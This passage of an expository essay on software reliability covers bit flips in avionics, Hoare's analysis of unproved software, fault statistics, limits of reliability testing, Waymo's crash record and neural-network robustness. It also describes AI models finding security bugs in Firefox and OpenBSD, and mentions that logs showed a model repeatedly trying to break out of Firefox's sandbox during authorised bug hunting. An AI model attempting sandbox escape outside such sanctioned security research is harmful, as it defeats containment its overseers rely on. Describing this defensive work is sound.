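Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that software can make a computer more or less vulnerable to flipped bits. Airliners rely mainly on several channels that check one another, but programmers also build protection into the software. Daniels helped write the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the software could detect the damage and restore the value from another. Daniels suspects that L104 added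 a function that the other channels didn't check and that had too little of this protection, but calls this a guess.

No published finding confirms the headlines' claim that a particle flipped a bit on that flight. The European regulator, EASA, issued *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) on 8 July. It keeps the ban on L104 but still describes the malfunctioning ELAC only as a "possible contributing factor". The American record also lists the software design as a possible factor and the investigation as ongoing. SIDC reports that Airbus arrived at the particle explanation by ruling out every other scenario it tried on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. That is reasonable evidence, but its strength depends on how complete the list of scenarios was.

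The Sun was probably not the cause. SIDC points out that there was no burst of solar particles that day, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more plausible. The powerful solar storm of November came almost two weeks after the flight.

An earlier accident shows why it is worth waiting for the final report. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air-data units had sent false spikes. Because of a flaw in the flight-control software, two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could make the computers push the nose down, even though the other two units were working. According to SIDC, the Australian investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely and blamed the combination of the faulty unit and the software.

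Daniels was surprised that L104 caused trouble so soon after its release, and inferred that flipped bits are fairly common in flight but that most aircraft systems tolerate them. If so, particles were probably also flipping bits in computers running the older software, without anyone on board noticing.

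## Why does unproved software work as well as it does?

The landing-gear software that Daniels helped write can survive flipped bits because its programmers planned for them. Programmers don't plan for particular design faults, but delivered programs contain many. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) quotes crude estimates of one to ten errors per thousand lines of professionally written code. Even the lower estimate, 0.1% of lines, is ten times the error rate that jessicata thought would cripple a computer. Yet telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year.

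In the mid-1970s, it seemed reasonable to predict that unreliable components would stop programs from growing much larger, and this fear helped to start research into proving programs correct. By 1996, programs had grown enormously, and hardly anyone had proved anything about them. Hoare, who had done as much as anybody to make such proofs possible, asked why the prediction had been wrong.

He also cited an analysis by MacKenzie, who had written about the VIPER affair. Of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, software errors caused only ten or so, mostly through wrong radiation doses given to cancer patients. That number looks too low, because the Patriot's clock error led to 28 deaths at Dhahran. Somebody must have left those out or put them under another heading. Such deaths can be hard to classify. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346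 people after software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down, but the software was doing what Boeing had specified. Still, adding the Dhahran deaths would bring the total to only about 40, a small share of several thousand.

### What programmers did instead of proving

Part of Hoare's answer was better management, especially reviews. At each stage of a project, designers had to explain their decisions to colleagues, who could send the work back. Hoare thought it much easier to find mistakes in an argument than in code. A step in an argument depends on at most two earlier steps, whereas a line of code can depend on every other line in the system.

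Testing was harder to explain because, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had pointed out, tests can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none. Hoare accepted this and compared software tests with those in a factory. When a product fails, a good manufacturer looks for what went wrong on the production line as well as mending the product. Similarly, a program's passing a severe set of tests the first time is evidence about the people and methods that produced it, and so about the parts that nobody tested. Hoare also mentioned some evidence that planning tests early makes a program more reliable even if there is no time to run them.

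Another reply to Dijkstra, from *Testing v. informal reasoning*, is that testing one case often reveals something about similar cases. For instance, when Csmith finds a compiler bug, reducing the test program to a smaller one that still fails often exposes several more bugs. The writer spent seven and a half years at a chip company that relied mainly on testing, and could recall only two bugs that customers had found, one of them a manufacturing defect. That is one person's memory of one company, and Intel's tests did not prevent the Pentium from being sold with a division fault. Still, the chip company's record is much better than that of most software companies.

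Other methods assumed that some mistakes would get through. Programmers avoided clever tricks, even when these would have saved time and memory, and wrote checks for conditions they believed could never arise. Hoare thought this might partly explain why normal operation used less than a fifth of a large system's code. Programs stopped waiting for a reply after a set time and ignored messages that looked implausible. Separate "audit" programs searched a system's tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values, which lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. If the whole system still got into a bad state, it could restart so quickly that hardly anybody noticed.

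An occasional lost call is acceptable in a telephone exchange, but Hoare warned that resetting records in this way could hardly be recommended for air traffic control. Protective code can also cause failures, as it did on Ariane 5.

Hoare believed that research on proofs had indirectly helped unproved software work. It provided a sound basis for languages in which the compiler checks what kind of data each variable can hold, and for programs divided into modules that hide their inner workings from one another. Millions of programmers benefited from these ideas without writing a proof.

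### Why swatting bugs works

Programmers also fix bugs as they turn up. Hoare compared this to swatting the mosquitoes that bite you without draining the swamp where they breed. The method is useless against mosquitoes but seems very successful with programs, where the rate of new bug reports soon falls. It is as if some bugs cause trouble right away and the others hardly ever do. Once the first kind are fixed, people can use the program comfortably, however many of the others remain.

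Hoare's explanation was that people are creatures of habit who use even the most general programs in "highly stereotyped ways", so they exercise only a tiny proportion of the possible paths through the code. The first tests and the first customers cover most of the paths people use. Once programmers have fixed the errors there, reports of new ones fall to a low and almost constant rate. Customers also learn to avoid the remaining errors, which is often less trouble than reporting them.

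Mistakes in 0.1% of a program's lines can do less harm than random errors in 0.01% of its operations, because a random error can affect any operation, while a design fault causes trouble only when particular data or circumstances occur.

### One common fault and a thousand rare ones

Suppose a program has 1,001 faults. One of them causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and each of the others in 1 of every 10 million. If no two faults strike in the same use, the overall failure rate is the sum of their rates:

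1/1,000 + 1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.0011

Someone who uses the program 100 times a day will see a failure about every nine days. Fixing the common fault lowers the failure rate to 0.0001 per use, or one failure every 100 days. This removes 91% of the failures but only 0.1% of the faults. Fixing 500 of the rare faults instead would have removed half the faults but less than 5% of the failures.

Testers don't need to know in advance which fault is the common one. If they test the program 5,000 times on inputs typical of real use, they have a 99.3% chance of triggering it, but only a 39% chance of triggering any of the other thousand. Such testing, like ordinary use, tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first.

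The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to reliability. A program with only the common fault would fail ten times as often as one with all thousand rare ones. But this calculation counts every failure as equally bad. *Software Reliability Theory* describes grading failures by severity, from minor to catastrophic. If one of the rare faults could give a patient a lethal dose of radiation, it should be fixed before the common one.

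### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Real software behaves much like this example. In 1984 Edward Adams published an analysis of problem records for nine IBM software products. For each product, he estimated how long a fault of a given kind would take, on average, to cause a problem on one machine. About a third of the faults in every product were in the rarest class, which took an average of 5,000 years. He could estimate such long times because many customers ran the same software. The figures for one product were as follows.

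| Average time for one fault to cause a problem | Share of faults | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 15.8 years | 2.1% | 12.8% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 1.58 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

The last column follows from the other two, because each class causes problems in proportion to its share of the faults divided by its average time. The faults in the bottom two rows, fewer than 2% of the total, caused about two thirds of the problems, while the 63% in the top two rows caused only 2.4%.

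Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from fixing a few common faults, which people found early in a product's life. After that, he thought the typical customer was better off waiting for a problem to occur, since each fix took work to install and might introduce a new mistake.

Hoare called his two populations of bugs a conjecture and wanted it tested. Adams's figures support the general idea but show a smooth spread instead of two groups. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) also assumes a smooth spread, citing a NASA study. In its model, faults are ranked from most to least common, and each one's failure rate is a fixed fraction of the rate of the one before. If that fraction were 0.9, fixing the most common remaining fault would always remove 10% of the remaining failures. Reliability would keep improving,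 though each fault would take longer to find than the last. On Hoare's view, the improvement more or less stops once the vicious bugs are gone.

Hoare also used the figure of 5,000 years. He inferred that if a typical error in a mature system would not recur for that long, and people detect a hundred new ones each year, the code must contain about half a million such errors. Correcting each one as soon as it was found would take a thousand years to lower the error rate by 20%, so he thought it better for both customer and supplier to leave them alone.

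This argument works only if the 5,000 years is everyone's use added together, but Adams's figures are for a single machine. If 1,000 machines are running the software, 500 faults of this kind will produce about a hundred problems a year, and fixing each fault when it first appears will remove 86% of them within ten years. So there may be far fewer of these faults than Hoare calculated. Popular software now runs on far more machines than IBM's did, and on a million of them, a single 5,000-year fault would cause about 200 problems a year, though each user would still be very unlikely to see it.

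### What had changed by 2012

John Regehr, a computer scientist who helped create Csmith, returned to Hoare's question in 2012. Some critical systems had grown at least a hundredfold since 1996, but most people could still use a computer all day without much trouble. Regehr thought Hoare should have said more about modularity, which Regehr ranked first among the reasons large programs can work. If the connections between modules are simple enough, a programmer working on one module can ignore most of the others, and the system's total size hardly matters.

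Proofs of whole programs had still not caught on, although programmers widely used tools that search code for simple mistakes without running it. *Software quality* (2018) found Hoare's question just as relevant six years later, when systems were even larger.

Regehr worried most about security. He thought developers were very bad at building systems that could withstand intruders, and that they relied on patching software after release. He knew of no better solution than proving security properties, though some would be hard even to state formally.

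### When someone chooses the inputs

The statistics of ordinary use apply only when nobody is trying to make the program fail. In the example, someone who uses the program 100 times a day will run into a particular rare fault about once in 274 years, but an attacker who knows about the fault can trigger it every time.

Removing most of the faults also helps much less against an attacker than it helps ordinary users. Suppose the developers have a 99% chance of finding and fixing each of the thousand rare faults, independently of the rest. Ordinary users will then see about 99% fewer failures. But about ten faults will probably remain, and an attacker needs to find only one that is serious enough. The chance that no faults remain is only about 1 in 23,000.

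In 2026, AI models found many such faults remaining in well-tested software. Mozilla already had a team hunting for security bugs in its browser, Firefox, every day, and in 2025 it usually fixed 20 to 30 a month. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then found 22 security bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 fixes in April for bugs from all sources.

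Many of these bugs were old. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) mentions an earlier study of the Mozilla and Eclipse projects, in which developers fixed most faults within three months, while others lasted up to a few years. Of the bugs Mozilla described in May, one was 15 years old and another 20. Fuzzers had missed a third for years, an overflow of a 16-bit number in the code that lays out tables. Another was in code that people inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. Fuzzing tests some parts of a browser much more thoroughly than others, and some of these bugs were triggered only by an unlikely combination of events in distant parts of the program.

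Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It based this rating on how the program crashed, usually without checking whether an attack would work. One such bug is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a restricted process called a sandbox, and an attacker normally has to break through several layers of defence. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox in several ways that relied on the same weakness, and Mozilla had changed the design to block them all instead of fixing them one by one. Mozilla saw in its logs that the AI repeatedly tried this route and failed.

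April's total of Firefox bugs was about 17 times the monthly average for 2025. The code can't have become 17 times worse in a few months, so the earlier figures mostly reflected how well people could search for bugs. For someone browsing the web, Firefox was probably about as dependable in March as in May. It had seemed secure partly because finding the bugs took so much skill and time.

The discoveries continued through the year. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports another set, found by one of OpenAI's models. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them rated high, according to the Japanese trade report Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). These counts are hard to compare between releases. Mozilla now lists separately many bugs that it used to group under one entry, and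 companies don't have to publish entries for bugs they find themselves, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. But security fixes do take up more of Firefox's engineering effort than before, 27% compared with about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026) in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report.

OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a much older bug. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found the 27-year-old flaw, which let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The notice that OpenBSD (2026) published with its fix on 25 March says only that invalid network packets "could crash the kernel". Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, points out that OpenBSD labelled this a reliability fix, that it took three lines of code, and that the crash had probably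 never happened in practice. The cause was a missing check on a number, which led to another integer overflow. Ordinary network traffic would hardly ever produce a number that caused the overflow, so 27 years of use had barely tested that case.

Anthropic also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library used by many other programs. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Hoare had described tests that aim to run every line of a program at least once. Such tests are good at catching typing errors, but they can miss a line that fails only on certain inputs.

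Attackers used to benefit from bugs that a skilled person could find and a machine could not, because they could spend months looking for one bug while the developers had to protect the whole program. This advantage shrinks if AI makes every such bug easy to find. Mozilla was optimistic, writing that "the defects are finite" and that developers can at last find them all. That may be true of a program that nobody changes, but the fixes in October suggest that Firefox's developers were not close to finding all its defects. They also keep adding code, and Mozilla warned that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand.

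More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, but two volunteers maintaining a library might receive as many bug reports and be unable to deal with them. A fix also protects only the people who install it. Adams's advice to wait for a problem before installing most fixes made sense for IBM's customers in 1984, but a break-in may be the first sign of a problem on a machine connected to the internet.

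### Does software "just kinda seem to work"?

cousin_it's remark that most things "just kinda seem to work" fairly describes ordinary use. Java's binary search and the OpenBSD code both seemed to work for years. Neither needed a proof to give good service, because the inputs that would have broken them hardly ever arose. Software doesn't need to be exact in every line when its mistakes are in places that people seldom reach.

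But the remark doesn't distinguish code that has worked by luck from code whose failures are rare for known reasons. A telephone exchange kept running because engineers had written programs to find and repair damaged records. In Firefox, an AI tried and failed to get past a change that blocked one route out of the sandbox, though old code without such protection did not hold up against it. Failures are also rare in the proved parts of CompCert, because of the proof.

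Knowing why a program works makes it possible to predict when it will stop working. Anyone who had worked out the size limit of Java's search could have warned that it would begin to fail as cheaper memory allowed larger arrays. Someone who knew only that it had always worked had no reason to expect this. Statistics can help estimate how much confidence a clean record deserves, but any estimate applies only to inputs like those that produced the record. The guidance software had an excellent record on Ariane 4, but that record was no guide to how it would behave on Ariane 5, where its inputs were different.

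## How much reliability can testing and use show?

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing might be very reliable, or it might fail every 500 hours on average and have been lucky. To work out how much a clean record proves, suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then

exp(−λT)

If λ is 3/T, this chance is exp(−3), or about 5%, and it is smaller at any higher rate. Statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the limit is 0.003 failures per hour, so the record is good evidence against an average of one failure every 300 hours, but not against one every 500 hours.

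Supporting the avionics target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit. Even with a thousand units running at once, it would take 340 years.

The bound holds only if the system gets the same mix of inputs in the test as in actual use. It also assumes that nobody changes the system during the test, since even a repair can introduce a new fault. Finally, it assumes that somebody notices every failure. Alibaba's faulty processors, for example, could have run for months with no recorded failures.

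### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, looked for a way round these numbers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found none. Their example was a computer with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and fault-tolerant systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

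One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix but on only 0.08% after its sixth. On a logarithmic scale the rates lie near a straight line, which would reach the target after 23 fixes if extended. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure on only about one input in 10¹⁴, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take some 340,000 years. Nobody could check that the line stays straight that far, either.

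Testing faster than real time helps with systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, one failure would be expected in about 1.3 years of testing at the same target rate. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it takes about as long as the flight time being simulated.

Cheap computing has weakened this part of the argument since 1993. A million simulated copies could run for a combined 10¹⁰ hours in little more than a year. But the result would depend on whether the simulator produces rare situations as often as they occur in the world. Nobody has observed the world long enough to check this for events that happen once in 10¹⁰ hours.

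Voting among separately written programs does not avoid the problem, because testers would have to show that the programs hardly ever fail together. Two programs that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably not do so in a century of testing. Butler and Finelli disliked the only two options they saw, which were to accept lower reliability or to stop expecting tests to measure it.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

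Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking how likely a program is to survive the next *t* hours. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with an observer's beliefs about the failure rate (the prior) and adjusts them to fit the evidence. Suppose the observer begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the plausibility of each rate λ is proportional to exp(−λT). Averaging the chance of survival over all the rates gives

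P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = T/(T + *t*)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same time again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For 95% confidence that it will get through a given period, it has to run without failing in a test 19 times as long as that period.

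This agrees with the 3/T bound, though it may sound gloomier. Under the same assumption, there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 3/T. Strictly, the bound itself measures only how surprising a clean record would be if the rate were higher, not the probability that the rate is below 3/T.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that an observer who finds all failure rates equally plausible is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. So they worked out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the program had a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the observer would already have to put that chance at 46% before the test, which would raise it by only four percentage points.

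A strong prior belief must be justified, and the development method's record provides only weak justification. If *n* earlier projects all succeeded, and the observer initially knew nothing about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short, even if it closely resembles the others.

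Littlewood and Strigini did not think the aviation target excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. They also accepted that some complex products had been extremely reliable, including American telephone switches that met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But establishing this took many copies and years of service, and a regulator has to decide before a system enters service.

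### What prior evidence can add

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the 3/T bound to driverless cars. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless car would have had to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* how far other evidence could reduce that distance. An assessor can seldom justify saying how likely each possible death rate is, but might be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is a hundred times safer than a human driver". The 90% confidence could be based on simulations, or on proofs about a simple safety system that can stop the car. Conservative Bayesian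 inference then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least reassuring answer.

Call the assessor's confidence θ, the hoped-for death rate ε, and the rate that the assessor wants to rule out *p*. As long as nobody dies, the least reassuring prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε and all the remaining doubt just above *p*, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. For 95% confidence, the death-free distance is then approximately

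n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

If *p* is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles. One who starts with 10% needs 476 million, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

By the same formula, an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no miles of driving. The method stops people from quietly adding detailed assumptions that they can't defend, but it doesn't test whether their one stated belief is too optimistic. Under this method, no amount of death-free driving will support a claim better than ε.

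A single death makes a big difference to the mileage needed. After one death, an observer who initially treated all rates as equally plausible needs 1.15 billion miles to support a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles. Conservative inference with 90% prior confidence requires 3.88 billion. After a death, the least reassuring prior is one that assigns the 90% probability to the car being nearly perfect. Such a car would almost never have killed anyone, so the death is strong evidence against the assessor's initial belief.

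More successful tests do not always justify more confidence in software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that the tests are not independent. If no test ever fails, the assessor's confidence eventually falls, because very similar tests would also produce a long run of successes. A few scattered failures can allow confidence to grow again.

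### A channel that might be perfect

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance about small, well-understood problems, though they believed no such problems existed yet. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby found a way to use a small program of that kind even if nobody is certain it is free of faults.

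Imagine a reactor with two separate shutdown systems, or channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is a complicated program that engineers have tested thoroughly. Channel B does much less and is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail to shut the reactor down when it should. The reactor is in danger only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

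P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be wrong, because a demand that is difficult for one program is often difficult for the other. But whether B is imperfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. If A's failure probability is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't make A more likely to fail on a particular demand.

Suppose that A fails on one demand in 10,000 and that B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in a million. Testing could support the figure for A with 30,000 representative failure-free tests, but supporting the one-in-a-million figure by testing alone would take about 3 million.

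In this argument, a proof about channel B is evidence that B is perfect. It lowers the 1% chance that B is imperfect, but not to zero, because the specification may omit a hazard or the proof checker may have a bug. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* estimates the remaining doubt from the operating record of similar earlier systems. By the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule, an assessor would need 98 similar programs, all verified and all perfect, to justify a figure of 1%. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which is a reason not to simply assume a small number.

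Multiplying the two numbers is also less safe when the assessor is unsure of both. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the two teams worked from a specification with a case missing. If so, A fails on 1% of demands and B is imperfect. If not, A fails on one demand in 100,000 and B is perfect. On average, A fails on about 0.011% of demands, and multiplying this by the 1% chance that B is imperfect gives roughly one in a million. The correct bound is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000, because A fails most often when B is imperfect. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, therefore proposed more cautious ways of using the result.

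The argument suits a reactor because shutting it down is a safe response. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for driverless cars, a simple monitor that doesn't depend on machine learning and brings the car to a safe stop. Such a monitor could justify some prior confidence, but stopping a car in moving traffic is less reliably safe than shutting down a reactor.

### What Waymo's record shows

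Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

Based on Waymo's rates, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death over that distance, while Waymo's cars had about 3. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are roughly 1,020 and 180. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

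Luck can't explain such a difference, because with 3 crashes observed, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 7.8, which is still 87% below 58. But a calculation from Waymo's published rates shows that the evidence varies a great deal between cities.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate |
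|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | Less than one in a billion |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 10 | 1 | About 0.1% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | Less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | About 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | About 15% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta because it had none there, but average human drivers would also have had about a one-in-seven chance of no serious crashes over the same distance.

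It is harder to be sure that the comparison is fair. Waymo adjusts for location but not for the time of day. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the results don't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The data cover surface streets in places with little snow. But Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal regulator, and it publishes the data behind its calculations, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

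Other evidence supports the company's results. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent cars with modern driver-assistance features. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and people have, without using mileage, and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's results. Only a very large bias could explain the gap between 182 injury crashes and more than 1,000, so the reduction in injuries seems well established for the streets where Waymo drove.

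Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. At the 2013 American rate, human driving would lead to about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just support a claim that Waymo was no worse. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a 2022 rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, at which the same claim would require about 224 million miles without a death. Neither national rate fits Waymo well, since both include rural roads and freeways.

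Driverless cars may also be involved in fatal accidents. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after another car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). If a study counts deaths regardless of blame, as Waymo does for injuries, a single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Small improvements take much longer to show. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference, with around 43 deaths over that distance.

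It is still reasonable to guess that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths, because they have far fewer of the serious crashes that kill people. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The guess would be wrong if the serious crashes that Waymo's cars do have were exceptionally deadly, and there have been too few to tell.

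### New software and new cities

The 271.3 million miles cover all of Waymo's software releases, which the company combines because splitting them up would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison. This is a sensible way to measure the company's effect on road safety so far, but it doesn't measure the reliability of the version now on the road. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. Waymo evaluates each new release separately before deployment rather than relying on its crash record to approve it.

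Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's driving record can count as evidence that a new version is safe. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

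Surprisingly, the last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed with no earlier driving to count. The assessor initially gave the old version a 90% chance of meeting a demanding safety goal, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. That leaves a 20% chance that the old car was excellent and the new one is not. No number of miles driven by the old car can reduce this doubt.

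Waymo's repairs show why an assessor might have such doubts. The company issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the American road-safety regulator began to examine in November 2026 whether the software fix had worked. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, and the regulator has not yet decided why. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the crash statistics, so those statistics could look excellent while this fault remained.

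Some failures also depend on where the cars go. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, describes a June 2026 recall after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, so the cars' good record on city streets helps little in predicting how they will behave on freeways.

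A large fleet can at least reveal common failures quickly. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At its usual crash rate, it would have two or three crashes with injuries each week. If a new release were only as safe as a human driver, there would be about 15 a week, and the company would notice within days. But human driving over those 100 million miles would lead to only about one death. Collecting 275 million miles on a single version would take 16 months at this rate of driving, and Waymo could not repair any fault it found until the end.

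## Can a neural network be shown to work on a stated domain?

Waymo's record shows how often its cars crash on certain city streets, but not what the neural networks inside them will do with a new image. A proof could in principle cover new images, just as the proof about binary search covers arrays that nobody has searched. But a proof requires a specification, and nobody has written one for most neural networks.

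### An exact calculation without an exact task

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Once training has set the weights, the network is as definite a program as Hoare's division program, because the weights determine the output for every input, apart from rounding.

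Two short conditions were enough to specify division, but nobody knows a formula that picks out exactly the grids of pixels that show a pedestrian. Anyone who had one could use it instead of a network. So to make a network that recognises pedestrians, developers collect photographs, ask people to label them, and train the network to reproduce the labels. The labels give the right answer only for those photographs. VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, takes in 150,528 numbers for each image. If each number has 256 possible values, the number of possible images is more than 360,000 digits long, but VGG-16's training set had only about a million labelled photographs.

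People would also disagree about some images, such as one of a person on a billboard. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its software had classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, lists among the gaps in current research the need for better tools to specify the data that a machine-learning component requires.

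### Robustness around one photograph

Without a specification of the task, researchers usually verify a narrower property called local robustness. A classifier computes a score for each class, such as "pedestrian" or "lamp post", and its answer is the class with the highest score. Take a photograph *a* that the network puts in class *c*. The network is locally robust at *a*, with radius ε, if changing each pixel value by at most ε never changes the answer:

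score_c(x) > score_j(x) for every other class *j* and every *x* with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for all *i*

The property matters because attackers can often change a network's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Testing can't rule out such alterations, because even a tiny colour photograph has too many possible versions to try. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can move up or down by as much as two of its 255 steps, a proof of local robustness covers up to 5³⁰⁷² versions of the photograph, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

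A network can be robust by this definition and still give wrong answers. For example, a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is robust at every photograph, for any radius.

A useful network can't be robust everywhere. With a radius of 8/255, each step can change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so 32 steps are enough to turn any photograph into any other. If no step could change the answer, the network would have to give every photograph the same answer. Researchers therefore pick particular photographs and try to prove robustness around each one, so the guarantee's domain is a collection of very small boxes around those photographs.

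A new photograph will almost never fall inside one of these boxes. If the camera moves slightly, a pixel at the edge of a dark coat can go from black to white, a far larger change than ε. A car could in theory run the verifier on each new photograph, but this would show only that similar photographs get the same answer, and that answer might be wrong.

### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify on paper. Its output is

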